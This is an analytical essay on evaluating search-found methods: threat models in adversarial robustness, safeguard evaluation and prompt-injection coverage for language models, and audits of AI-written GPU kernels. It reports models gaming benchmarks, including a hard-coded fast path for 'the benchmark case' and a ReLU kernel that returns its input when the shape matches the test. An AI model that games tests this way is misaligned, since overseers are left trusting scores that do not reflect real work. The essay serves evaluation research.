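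The norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most images it is a large change as measured by any of these norms.

Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small-norm changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Instead, the best solutions optimized the toy measure directly and did not seem to carry over. Gilmer and colleagues prefer work such as a spam filter designed against an evasion that spammers were using, which addressed a real problem for email providers even though the filter still made mistakes in the worst case.

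Carlini and colleagues concede that norm bounds are "highly limited". They argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, so robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient. This is right if the realistic attacker can make every change the norm-bounded attacker can, since the worst case over a larger set of changes is at least as bad. But real attackers sometimes have fewer options, and the spam filter was useful without being robust in the worst case. Testing under a convenient limit is therefore better for rejecting defenses than for accepting them.

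Goodfellow, also one of Gilmer's coauthors, disagreed with parts of the paper. He defended small-norm research as basic science that might help security later. He also wanted researchers to approximate deployment conditions, including how often an attacker is present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended classifier was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

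Experience with language models has made the convenient rules look better. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an image defense has a natural reference point, because the correct label depends on the original image. A language model should never produce certain harmful outputs, whatever the input, so researchers let attackers use any input. Without a bound on the attacks, researchers struggle to compare defenses. Rando and colleagues recommend that papers aimed at scientific understanding study well-defined subproblems, and that every paper state whether its purpose is scientific understanding or real-world security.

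*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a practical reason. Outside researchers broke more than 50 defenses in the earlier literature, but similar checks on language models take so many resources that fewer people will do them. A simple, shared test would at least make the remaining checks comparable.

### Attacks that nobody planned for

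Another response to the convenience problem is to keep the stated limit but also measure what happens beyond it. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) compare the problem to a mismatch between training and test data. They trained image classifiers to withstand one kind of change and tested them on six others, including simulated fog and snow. They advise against training on those six, which would then no longer be a far holdout.

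The score is 100 times a model's accuracy under a given kind of change, divided by the best accuracy obtained by training against that kind. The table shows models trained against $L_\infty$ changes of increasing size.

| Training bound | Ordinary accuracy | Score on $L_\infty$ changes | Average score on six other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
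| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a bound of 4, the protection carries over. From 4 to 16, the $L_\infty$ score rises by 17 points while the other score falls by almost 5. Kang and colleagues suggest that the models fit $L_\infty$ changes in a way that hurts generalization. A team that checked only the $L_\infty$ score would pick 16 and miss the loss.

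However, the models also became less accurate on ordinary images. Between 4 and 16, ordinary accuracy and the average score on the six other kinds both fell by about 11% in relative terms, so a general loss of accuracy could explain the whole decline in the average score. By 32, the average score had fallen by 25% and ordinary accuracy by only 16%, which fits specialization better. The model trained at 16 still scored far above the undefended model on changes it never saw, so its protection is partly general.

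Which defense works better can also depend on whether the test stays within the stated limits. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares adversarial training with purification, which cleans up an input before classifying it. Adversarial training did better against different attacks within one bound, while purification did better against kinds of change not covered in training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), larger language models kept more of their robustness under one modified threat model, but models of all sizes lacked robustness under another.

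*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that most defenses are still tied to one predefined threat, and that robustness to changes of one size carries over poorly to other sizes. Training against large changes even makes a model somewhat less robust to small ones.

### What language-model defenses should state

Language models have no natural norm bound, so recent guidance asks developers to describe a defense's limits in words and budgets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what each safeguard must prevent, the attackers they have in mind and their assumptions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that evaluators match their effort to the assumed attacker's skill and register that choice in advance.

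The number of attempts is an obvious limit to state. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting results at attempt budgets fixed in advance, along with how the attempts depend on each other, when the tester stopped and who or what judged success. Attempts also take very different amounts of effort, so *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures effort in computation. For defenses that try to stop outsiders from training a copy of a model on its answers, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes stating the number of queries, the number of distinct prompts and what the interface reveals.

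Defenders also need to say which kinds of attack they tested. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection along nine dimensions, such as whether the planted instruction comes from a source the system trusts. Nine existing benchmarks together left 13% of the pairwise combinations of categories untested. Chang and colleagues then took 40 benchmark cases on which a recent model had resisted every attack, and rewrote them to have three properties they chose. With no added defense, the model failed on 7 of the 40. They had picked the model partly for its perfect record on the original cases, so a slightly worse result was likely anyway, but that alone doesn't explain 7 failures.

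They ask defense authors to state separately which categories they evaluated, which ones their defense mitigates, and which combinations are out of scope. This helps users tell a badly built defense from one with a built-in limit. A defense that restricts only untrusted sources can't stop an instruction from a trusted source, however well it is built.

Limits can also concern subject matter or deployment. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests safeguards against weapons development and offensive hacking. It treats failure there as a sign of weakness in other areas, since developers have put the most effort into these two. Good results in these best-defended areas, however, are little evidence of strong safeguards elsewhere. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* calls for a separate report for each major deployment configuration,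 because companies may offer the same model with different safeguards.

### Scope statements for safety methods

Developers of other safety methods could publish a similar statement. It should cover at least the model families, the task types, the access the method needs and the degree of optimization it can withstand. The table applies this to the label-correction idea from the weak-to-strong search, as the AI agents developed it on chat.

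| Part | What to name | Label-correction idea |
|---|---|---|
| Model families | Families, sizes and stage of training | A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model as teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model as student |
| Task types | Subject and form of answer | Choosing the better of two chat replies |
| Access | What the method must read or change | The teacher's confidence, the strength of the student's preferences, and the student's weights for training |
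| Degree of optimization | How hard anything pushes against the method | Ordinary teacher mistakes, which nobody chose in order to mislead the student |

Developers most easily forget the last row, because an ordinary benchmark contains no reminder of it. Suppose a team builds a grader that scores answers for honesty, and it works when a model writes four answers and the team keeps the highest-scoring one. In the earlier calculation for candidates of equal quality, the top score was inflated by about 1 standard deviation of noise with 4 candidates and by about 3.2 with 1,000. A test with four answers therefore doesn't support using the grader with a thousand. Training a model to score well puts even more pressure on the grader, because training rewards any dishonest answer the grader misses. The team should state how many answers it selected from and whether it trained against the grader.

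Carlini and colleagues also advise researchers to say so if a defense works only on images, and otherwise to try it on at least one other domain. By the same reasoning, a team that doesn't restrict its method to one model family should test it on another.

### A new model family is not an adversary

The analogy with threat models is limited because an attacker looks for the worst case, while a new model family is merely different. A single image that fools a classifier can refute a claim about all permitted changes, but it is weak evidence of how common such failures are, because someone searched for it. If a method fails on a new family that nobody picked for its difficulty, failures are probably fairly common. A failure on a distant holdout can therefore be stronger evidence against a method's everyday usefulness than a successful attack outside the bound, even if neither refutes the stated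 claim.

There is also no known way to measure the distance between model families, such as Qwen and Claude, as a norm can be used to calculate whether a change to an image is larger than 1.5. A team therefore has to state a method's limits as a list of tested families or a prerequisite that a model must meet.

The rule about staying within the threat model binds only researchers who want credit for breaking a defense. Attackers ignore it, and ordinary deployment can take a method outside its threat model without anyone intending harm. Companies replace the underlying model, users bring new tasks, and a method developed for chat ends up being used to supervise code. The original developers usually can't prevent these changes. The AI Security Institute therefore recommends reassessing safeguards regularly after deployment. If a method has a measurable prerequisite, such as good zero-shot predictions,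 the company could measure it again whenever it changes the model or the task, and stop relying on the method if the result falls below the stated threshold.

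## Cases that fall between overfitting and scope

A published scope condition specifies where a method is supposed to work. Methods found by search rarely come with one, and when they fail on a distant holdout, the scores alone are often consistent with either overfitting or limited scope. The August 2026 audit by Gallego, the source of the leakage bound above, contains many such failures. Its methods are short programs, so anyone can read the code and usually find out why one failed.

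### The kernel audit

The programs are GPU kernels, which repeat one calculation many times in parallel on a graphics chip. Gallego used 22 tasks. Ten come from scientific computing and first appeared in Gallego's *Metal-Sci* (2026), and the other 12 come from cryptography.

For each task, a language model (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5) received a description and a working but slow kernel. In every round it wrote a new version, and a test program ran that version on the task's measured configurations, usually three. A configuration is a group of settings, such as the grid size, the prime number used in the arithmetic or the distribution of the input data. For each configuration, the program reported to the model whether the output was correct and how close the speed came to the hardware's limit. The overall score was the geometric mean of those speeds, or zero if any output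 was wrong. A new version replaced the current best if it scored higher.

After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final kernel on a hidden configuration that had not been used in the search. The test was fair because the task descriptions required kernels to read their settings at run time and work for other values.

Of the 65 searches, 53 produced a win, meaning a final kernel at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. On the hidden configuration, 37 of those kernels were still at least 5% faster. The audit sorted the other 16 by cause of failure. Speedups in the table are relative to the starting kernel, so a value below 1 means the kernel became slower.

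| Cause of failure | Number | Example | Measured speedup | Hidden speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the measured configurations | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong on unmeasured configurations | 2 | Lookup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong output |
| Fitted to the statistics of the measured data | 3 | Buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Benign, no headroom | 2 | Number-theoretic transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 |

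**Tuned to the measured configurations.** In the sumcheck task, the kernel multiplies matching entries from $d$ tables and adds up the products. Every measured configuration had $d = 2$, while the hidden one had $d = 3$ and a different prime. In round 4, Opus 4.7 added a hand-optimized path for $d = 2$, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left a slower general path for everything else. The task description prohibited hard-coding such values, and the code stayed within that rule because it read $d$ at run time before checking whether it was 2.

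A kernel can also be tuned this way without containing such a check. For a different kind of multiplication, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared subroutine to use small lookup tables. The measured calculation uses the subroutine three times per thread, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as before. The hidden calculation uses it 15 times. At that count the tables no longer fit in the chip's fastest memory, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times its starting speed. The model's ten rounds of written reasoning contain no mention of the hidden type of calculation.

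The lookup task required code for two primes, but the measured configurations used only one. Gemini's code for the other prime contained a constant that was off by 5 in about 9 billion. No test ran that code during the search, so the error went unnoticed. This looks more like an ordinary bug than overfitting, because the wrong constant didn't raise the measured score.

The other kernel in this group is harder to excuse. Opus 4.7 sped up a sampling task 10.6 times, partly by writing fixed-size versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. It sent every other case to the 32-dimensional version, so the output was wrong for the hidden case, which had 24 dimensions.

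Standard benchmarks can miss both kinds of mistake. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that KernelBench, a popular set of 250 kernel-writing problems, checks each kernel on five random inputs of one fixed shape. The researchers modified nine kernels to include errors typical of language models. Their checker, which varies the shape, caught all nine and passed all 15 correct kernels.

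Gemini's kernel for the bucket task was fitted to the statistics of the measured data. The kernel adds points on a curve into numbered buckets. In the measured data, the points were spread evenly across the buckets, but in the hidden data about 38% of them went to a single bucket. The kernel gave each bucket to one worker, which processed its points one after another, so the other workers had to wait for the busiest one.

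In one benign case, Gemini sped up a number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, mostly at small sizes. At the larger hidden size, memory speed limited the old and new kernels equally, so no improvement to the calculation could have made the new kernel run faster.

Gallego also traced three searches by running each successive best kernel on the hidden configuration afterward. The measured and hidden scores moved together at first. Once a kernel tuned to the measured configurations became the best, the measured score kept rising, but on the hidden configuration the kernels either ran slower than the starting kernel or produced wrong output.

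### Wins that passed because of a leak

Some of the 37 successes are also doubtful. Three of the cryptography descriptions accidentally revealed the hidden configuration, and four winning kernels contained code written specifically for it.

| Task | Model | Measured speedup | Hidden speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak hash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| Kyber transform | GPT-5.5 | 3.92 | 4.08 |
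| Hash chain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| Hash chain | GPT-5.5 | 15.7 | 15.4 |

The Kyber description, for example, gave the modulus as "3329 or 8380417". The search measured only 3329, but GPT-5.5 wrote separate optimized code for each, so passing the hidden test showed only that the model had read the description. Without these four, 33 of the 53 wins (62%) transferred.

To test whether the leak caused this, Gallego ran 18 new searches, giving each of the three models each of the three tasks once with the original description and once with the hidden configuration redacted. With the original descriptions, four kernels again had special code for the hidden configuration. With the redacted descriptions, the model-task pairs that had produced those four kernels produced no such code. GPT-5.5 did write code for the hidden case on the redacted hash-chain task, apparently because the hidden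 width is a public standard. It optimized a range of widths, and its full 20.7-fold speedup carried over to the hidden configuration.

It is less clear that the leak improved hidden scores. Seven of nine kernels passed with the original descriptions and eight of nine with the redacted ones. Gallego highlights GPT-5.5 on the Kyber task, where the hidden speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68 after redaction. But on the same task Gemini's rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus 4.7 went from wrong output to 2.29. Both models had passed in the original audit with the same leaky description, so results evidently vary a lot from one search to the next, and each condition had only one search per model and task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models write special code for a configuration they have read about, but it doesn't reliably show how much that code helped.

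### How reliable the grades are

An AI grader, Claude Fable 5, assigned the causes using a fixed list of criteria, and for each one it had to cite a piece of code or a measurement. A second AI grader judged 21 kernels without seeing the first grades, and the two agreed on 15.

Most of the disagreements were about borderline cases. For the kernel with the lookup tables, the graders agreed on what had gone wrong but not on whether to call it tuning to a configuration or fitting the statistics of the data. Both are forms of overfitting, so the distinction hardly matters here. The graders also disagreed about two Opus 4.7 kernels with hidden speedups of 0.94 and 0.97. The first grader considered these overfitted, and the second thought the slowdowns were noise. Some failures don't have an obvious cause, even with the full code and every measurement.

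### The argument that the distinction is only verbal

A skeptic could take cases like these to show that "overfitted" and "limited in scope" are two names for one thing. This deflationary argument has six steps:

1. Suppose a method relies on a regularity that every development family has and the far holdout lacks.
2. The method is overfitted, because its gain depends on a peculiarity of the development set.
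3. The method is also narrow, because it works wherever the regularity holds, including in places nobody has tested.
4. Both descriptions therefore imply the same score for the method on every model and task.
5. If two descriptions imply the same scores everywhere, they differ only in tone.
6. So only the scores across domains are real, and the choice of label just expresses blame or approval.

The sumcheck kernel is a good example. Someone who calls it overfitted will expect exactly the same timings as someone who calls it a good kernel for $d = 2$.

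Loose use of the word "overfitting" also helps the skeptic. *train test split* (2025), a blog post, describes three kinds of overfitting that Benjamin Recht distinguishes. One of them, "contextual" overfitting, occurs whenever new data differ from the training data, so every failure on a far holdout would count as overfitting. The post also simulates a benchmark with 100 test examples. In one run, the best of 24 models scored 93% on the benchmark, but its true accuracy was 91%. The blogger calls such a gap partly adaptive overfitting but suspects that Recht might not, because the ranking of the models would stay the same. They would disagree only about what to call the gap, since the post says overfitting has no consistent definition.

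The argument doesn't apply to adaptive overfitting. In that case, contrary to step 4, the two explanations imply different scores on a fresh near holdout, because a lucky gain disappears there while a narrow method's gain remains.

For a development-specific regularity, the first four steps seem right. Step 5 is the weak one, because "overfitted" also describes how a method relates to the search that produced it. If a programmer who only ever needs $d = 2$ wrote the sumcheck kernel by hand, with identical code and timings, nobody would call it overfitted. Whether a method is overfitted therefore can't be determined from its scores alone.

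Where a kernel came from matters to anyone deciding whether to search again, even if, as the skeptic could reply, it doesn't matter to users who already know how the kernel performs on everything they need. A better search might remove a limit that the original search created, but it can't remove one that the task imposes. Telling these limits apart requires looking beyond the method's scores to what would have happened under other conditions.

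### Whether another development set would have produced the same method

If a search fitted a method to its development set, a search on a different set would probably have produced a different method. Researchers could test this on the sumcheck task by swapping the configurations, measuring $d = 3$ during the search and keeping $d = 2$ hidden. If Opus 4.7 then wrote a fast path for $d = 3$, they could conclude that the original fast path came from the choice of configurations and not from anything special about $d = 2$.

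Gallego didn't run this swap, but he did repeat three Opus 4.7 searches on the same configurations with fresh randomness:

- On sumcheck, the new kernel was 5.3 times as fast on the measured configurations and again about 11% slower on the hidden one. This time it had no check for $d = 2$. It had optimized the arithmetic for the measured prime instead.
- On the multiplication task, none of the ten new kernels beat the starting one, so the earlier win did not recur.
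- On the hash chain, where the original kernel had transferred, the model arrived at essentially the same design, with a speedup of 17.6 on both measured and hidden configurations.

The overfitted designs changed from one search to the next, while the general one recurred. One would expect this if the details of an overfitted method are partly accidental, though three searches is a small sample.

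In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found four kernels that had exploited features of the test data or set-up. One, for example, replaced a normalization step with a constant that happened to be right for the test inputs. When the researchers removed the test inputs from the prompts and asked the models for new kernels, the shortcuts disappeared.

A method can pass this test and still be poor. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models wrote kernels for ten different input sizes. For matrix multiplication, up to 78% of the kernels used one of the same three values for a setting that controls how the work is divided, regardless of the size requested. A standard tuning program found faster settings. Other sizes would have led to much the same kernels, but only because the models defaulted to the same few values and made little use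 of the task's details. Stability across development sets therefore shows only that a method wasn't fitted to one of them.

The test is also least useful in the skeptic's example. If every available model family has the regularity, a search on a new selection of families may well find the same method again. Researchers would have to build a family without the regularity, for instance by training a small model on different data.

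### Whether one method could work in both places

A limit is more likely to come from the search if another method works on both the development material and the far holdout, without performing much worse on the development material. The audit allows this comparison because three models worked on the same tasks. The table pairs each kernel that failed with the best kernel that transferred for the same task. No model had access to the hidden configuration during any of these searches.

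| Task | Kernel that failed: measured, hidden | Kernel that transferred: measured, hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck | Opus 4.7: 8.14, 0.90 | GPT-5.5: 10.1, 4.28 |
| Lookup | Gemini: 36.5, wrong | GPT-5.5: 46.0, 27.2 |
| Multiplication | Opus 4.7: 2.10, 0.34 | GPT-5.5: 4.25, 4.49 |
| Poseidon2 hash | GPT-5.5: 1.25, 0.92 | Opus 4.7: 1.63, 1.06 |
| Merkle tree | GPT-5.5: 1.41, 0.95 | Gemini: 1.35, 1.16 |
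| Folding round | GPT-5.5: 1.34, 0.94 | Opus 4.7: 1.29, 1.41 |

In the first four tasks, the kernel that transferred was also faster than the narrow kernel on the measured configurations, and in the last two it was about 4% slower. These six tasks include seven of the eight cryptography failures that had a cause other than missing headroom. Calling the kernel specialized is a weak defense for those seven, because specializing gained almost no speed.

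The comparison is informative only if the search for the general method did not use scores from the far holdout. Otherwise, anyone could join two methods with a switch, such as "use this one on chat and that one on code", and the result would work on both.

Sometimes a more general method would perform worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a GPT-5.5 kernel that is 2.2 times as fast as the standard software on a network layer with 64 channels. The number 64 is fixed in the code, which lets the compiler lay out all 64 steps in advance and keep the intermediate results in the chip's fastest memory. Much of that gain would disappear with a variable number of channels, so the kernel is better described as limited in scope than as overfit.

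### The zebrafish study

The clearest evidence that a search can create an unnecessary limit comes from neuroscience. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish larva that swims and turns in response to moving stripes. They knew every connection in its simulated brain, so they could check whether a model had found the real mechanism or a shortcut.

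The task was to predict the activity of 36 groups of neurons from their past activity, what the fish saw and whether it was swimming. The researchers recorded neural activity under four patterns of motion across the two eyes. They used three patterns for the search, keeping the last 20% of each recording as a near holdout, and kept the fourth pattern as a far holdout. Gemini 3 Flash wrote and revised up to 500 prediction programs per search, using validation error on the three search patterns as the score.

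They ran two searches. In the unconstrained search, the model could write any program. In the constrained search, the prompt also described the wiring, meaning which neurons connect to which, but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. In both prompts, they warned the model that the test would contain unfamiliar visual patterns. The table gives the average prediction error, with activity on a scale from 0 to 1.

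| | Unconstrained search | Constrained search |
|---|---|---|
| Best program, near holdout | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Best program, far holdout | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Median of top 50, near holdout | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Median of top 50, far holdout | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |

On familiar patterns, both searches found almost perfect programs. On the new pattern, the best constrained program's error was about 500 times smaller than the best unconstrained program's. The median errors differed by less, a factor of about 28, because the best unconstrained program, the one that near-holdout score would have selected, did much worse on the new pattern than most of its close competitors.

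The unconstrained program's code and behavior show why it failed. In the simulated brain, one large group of neurons gets its input from an earlier group and has no connections within itself. The unconstrained program predicted this group mostly from its own past activity, which worked as long as the patterns were familiar. The constrained program used the earlier group and also correctly identified which connections excite and which inhibit.

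The constrained program did better than the unconstrained one even on the three patterns of motion that the unconstrained program could be said to specialize in. Specializing therefore brought no benefit, and by this test the unconstrained program was overfitted, even though it had passed a near holdout with an error of 0.00005.

This result is only a limited guide to other searches. The simulated circuit is itself a general solution, so Lueckmann and colleagues could be sure that one existed. The constraint also came from outside knowledge, and the prompt included both the wiring diagram and which visual signal drives which neuron. An unconstrained search might never have found the general program. Researchers who develop training methods for language models usually have no equivalent of the wiring diagram and can't be sure that a general method exists. If they find one, that is strong evidence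 that the limit was unnecessary, but they may fail simply because they haven't looked hard enough.

### Whether the restriction would help a stranger

Another check is to imagine someone who reads only the restriction and knows nothing about the search. If the restriction describes a situation people could be in, and the method helps them there, the method has a real domain.

Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in which restricting a method's scope would leave it with no use. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checked whether its input had the same shape as the test input and, if so, returned it unchanged. All the test numbers were non-negative, so the output was correct, and the kernel appeared to be 374 times as fast as the standard software. An accurate restriction would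 limit the kernel to inputs without negative numbers, but nobody with such inputs would need ReLU.

The kernel for 64 channels is different, because anyone whose network has a 64-channel layer could use it. Two AI judges called it a hack, since it gives wrong results with more than 64 channels. Zhang and colleagues overruled them because a human engineer would have specialized the kernel the same way. They vary the values in their hidden tests but not the shapes, since they regard specializing in a shape as legitimate.

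Gallego treats similar specialization as a failure. The difference is mostly in the task requirements. KernelBench fixes the input shape, while Gallego's task descriptions required kernels to handle other settings. A specialized method can therefore be useful to someone else even if it didn't meet the requirements of its original task.

This means the tests can also disagree. "Use for sumcheck with $d = 2$" would help somebody, because an 8-fold speedup is worth having. Yet GPT-5.5's kernel shows that the limit was unnecessary. It is sensible to conclude that the search overfitted but its result is still usable within its limits, at least until someone finds the better kernel. The skeptic is right that both labels can fit one method, but one describes the search and the other describes its result.

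### Cases that remain undecided

The bucket kernels are the hardest to classify. Opus 4.7 and Gemini used quite different designs, but both assumed evenly spread data. Opus's kernel was 8.36 times as fast on the measured data and 1.18 times as fast on the hidden data, which barely counts as a success. Neither kernel is fast on both kinds of data, and perhaps no kernel can be. "Use when the points are evenly spread" is a useful restriction, and users can check it by counting. If someone found a kernel that was fast on both, these two would look overfitted. Until then, limited scope is at least as plausible.

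One of the kernels that the graders disagreed about simulates a magnet on a grid. During the search, Opus 4.7's version was already 4% slower than the starting kernel on both of the larger measured grids. Its average speedup of 1.13 came entirely from the smallest grid, where it must have been about 1.57 times as fast. On the hidden grid, which was between the two larger ones in size, it was 6% slower. If these slowdowns are real, the kernel is faster only on small grids and was selected because the score averaged over sizes. The slowdowns could also be noise, in which case the kernel makes no difference on large grids, where there may just be little room for improvement. Repeated timings on more grid sizes could show which explanation is right with little compute.

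Another kernel that Zhang and colleagues class as a hack seems partly defensible. It computes running products along rows of 32,768 numbers and stops when the product reaches zero, because it has already filled the rest of the row with zeros. The test numbers were mostly below 1, so the product became too small for the computer to represent within about 150 steps, and the kernel was 4.3 times as fast as the standard software. With larger inputs the product wouldn't reach zero and the kernel would keep multiplying, so one of the AI judges was wrong to claim that such inputs would produce wrong answers. The output is correct for any ordinary finite numbers, and only the speed depends on the test data. Whether that is overfitting depends on whether anyone needs running products that reach zero almost immediately, which seems unlikely but not impossible.

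It is also unclear whether the weak-to-strong idea that made performance worse on code was overfit or just limited in scope. The top-scoring idea from the same search did better on all three tasks, which suggests that the other idea's limit was avoidable. But the top-scoring idea also did much worse on code than on chat, so code may be harder for any method of this kind. Nobody has repeated the search with code as the development task, which would show whether the agents arrive at the same ideas without chat scores to guide them.

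## Reading a series of holdouts at increasing distance

A single far holdout usually differs from the development set in several ways. When Wen and colleagues tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4, they changed the model family, the model's size, the dataset and the training infrastructure at once, so even a clear failure would not have shown which change caused it. A graded series of holdouts changes one factor per step and leaves everything else as it was during the search.

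| Step | What changes | What a drop in the method's gain suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh near data | Only the questions | The search picked a lucky candidate |
| New dataset, same task | Source, wording and format | The method relies on how someone built the old dataset |
| Larger model, same family | Size | The method corrects mistakes that larger models don't make, or it needs retuning |
| New model family | Training data, design and habits | The method relies on something peculiar to the old family |
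| New task type | What the model has to do | The new task lacks something the method needs |

A drop at any step after fresh near data could come from a regularity specific to the development data or from the method's limited domain, as with the distribution gap described earlier.

Some steps isolate a factor better than others. A larger model from the same family usually shares the smaller one's chat format and much of its training data. A model from a new family differs in both, and researchers can't vary them separately without training models from scratch.

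Researchers should return to the development settings before each step, because otherwise the changes accumulate and a late drop in performance could come from any of them. But two changes can also cause a drop together that neither causes alone. *WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets for studying shifts between training and test data. On its satellite image dataset, the gap in accuracy between world regions appeared only when the images also came from a different period. So it makes sense to end the series with a holdout that changes everything at once.

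A sharp drop at one step gives researchers a factor to investigate, but a smooth decline is harder to interpret. Suppose a method gains 12 points on fresh near data, then 9, 6, 3 and 0 at successive steps. The method may be sound but running out of suitable questions. For example, it may gain 12 points only on questions where the model's untrained answer is usually right, and the share of such questions may fall from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. The same scores could also come from a method that combines four tricks worth 3 points each, if every trick exploits a different quirk of the development data and one quirk disappears at each step. The smoothness may also be an accident of the design, because the researchers decide how far apart to place the steps.

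### Two controls

Researchers can measure how much harder the new material is by running a baseline that did not come from a search, such as the untrained model or a standard published method, at every step in the series. A baseline found by searching the same development data would have an inflated score on that data. If 3 points of that score were inflation, researchers would mistake the loss of those points on new material for added difficulty, and would underestimate the loss specific to the searched method.

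In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a baseline like this for AI agents that write machine learning algorithms. The agents developed each algorithm on some datasets, and the researchers tested it on others that the agents never saw. They compared the agents' algorithms with standard implementations using Elo ratings, which rank competitors by who beats whom, as in chess. The standard implementations scored 1129 on the development datasets and 1144 on the unseen ones.

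This is weak evidence that the agents had overfitted, which is how Goldie and colleagues read it. The two 95% intervals overlap heavily, and on the tasks where agents had to write every component, the baseline's rating fell on unseen data. The agents' broken code is stronger evidence. Many of their programs failed because they hard-coded details of the development datasets, such as the shape of the data.

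Researchers need a second control, a method tuned on the far domain itself, to find out whether a higher score on the far holdout was possible. The baseline can't show this. *WILDS* gives the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs, trained on photographs from Europe and tested on photographs from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out, so a low score in North America could be due to harder photographs rather than the change of region. The researchers trained another model on a mixture of European and North American photographs and tested it on the same North American photographs. It scored 63.3, compared with 49.6 for the model trained only on Europe, so a score at least 13.7 points higher was possible.

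The same control can also suggest that a performance gap does not come from a mismatch between training and test data. *WILDS* applied it to records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Predictions were much worse for some racial groups and locations, and training models specifically on those groups or locations did not reduce the disparities. *WILDS* suggests that the records for these groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

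For a searched method, the second control requires splitting the far material in two, tuning on one half and testing everything on the other. The tuned method should get roughly the same amount of search as the original. Its scores must not inform the original search, or the far holdout becomes part of the development set.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran baselines on every holdout in a real series. Over eight days, their system proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code and accepted seven that raised its score on a set of research tasks. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a commercial agent that people had developed over two years. Because the system had used that score to select rewrites, the researchers then ran the final agent, the starting agent and the commercial agent on four outside benchmarks.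 Three contained familiar kinds of task, and the fourth contained a new kind, improving the core of a physics-based weather model.

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks and matched or beat the human-built one. Some of the largest gains were on the weather task, so the improvement did not shrink with distance. The baselines make this more convincing. An easy task would have helped all the agents, but the final agent found much the same solution in all three of its runs, while the starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable one at most once. However, the weather benchmark was a single task, so the three runs show that the agent does well on it reliably but provide only one data point for a claim about new domains.

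### A worked example

Suppose a search on one model family produces a method that scores 40% on the near holdout that helped select it, 38% on fresh near data, and 12% on a new family. A baseline scores 20% on each near set and 17% on the new family.

| | Near | Fresh near | New family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 40 | 38 | 12 |
| Baseline | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Gain | 20 | 18 | −5 |

The method's score drops by 28 points in total. It loses 2 points on fresh near data, where the baseline loses nothing, so those 2 come from selection. The baseline loses 3 points on the new family, so another 3 points of the method's drop come from that family's difficulty. The remaining 23 are specific to the method. Its gain over the baseline falls by the same 23 points, from 18 on fresh near data to −5 on the new family.

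With 200 questions in each set, the difference between 40% and 38% has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the 2-point and 3-point differences could both be noise. The 23-point difference has a standard error of about 5.7 points if the four scores behind it are independent, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain it. The difference could still be much larger or smaller on another new family.

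If the method had just stopped helping, it would have scored 17%, the same as the baseline. Its score of 12% suggests that it made performance worse, which a lack of headroom can't easily explain. However, a 5-point deficit on 200 questions is not firm evidence.

The series cannot show whether the 23 points are due to overfitting or limited scope. Suppose the method uses a model's stated confidence, which is accurate in the old family and misleading in the new one. Someone could say that the search fitted a peculiarity of the old family, or that the method requires this accuracy and works wherever a model's confidence has it, and both descriptions predict 38% and 12%.

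The second control is a method tuned on the new family. If it scores 35% there, the new family has plenty of room for improvement, and researchers can then run the same method on the old family. If it scores 37% on the old family, one method works on both, and the original method's limit was avoidable. If it scores only 21% on the old family, each family may need its own method, and limited scope becomes more plausible. If the tuned method scores only 18% on the new family, there may be nothing to gain there, and the original method's failure to help is only weak evidence against that method.

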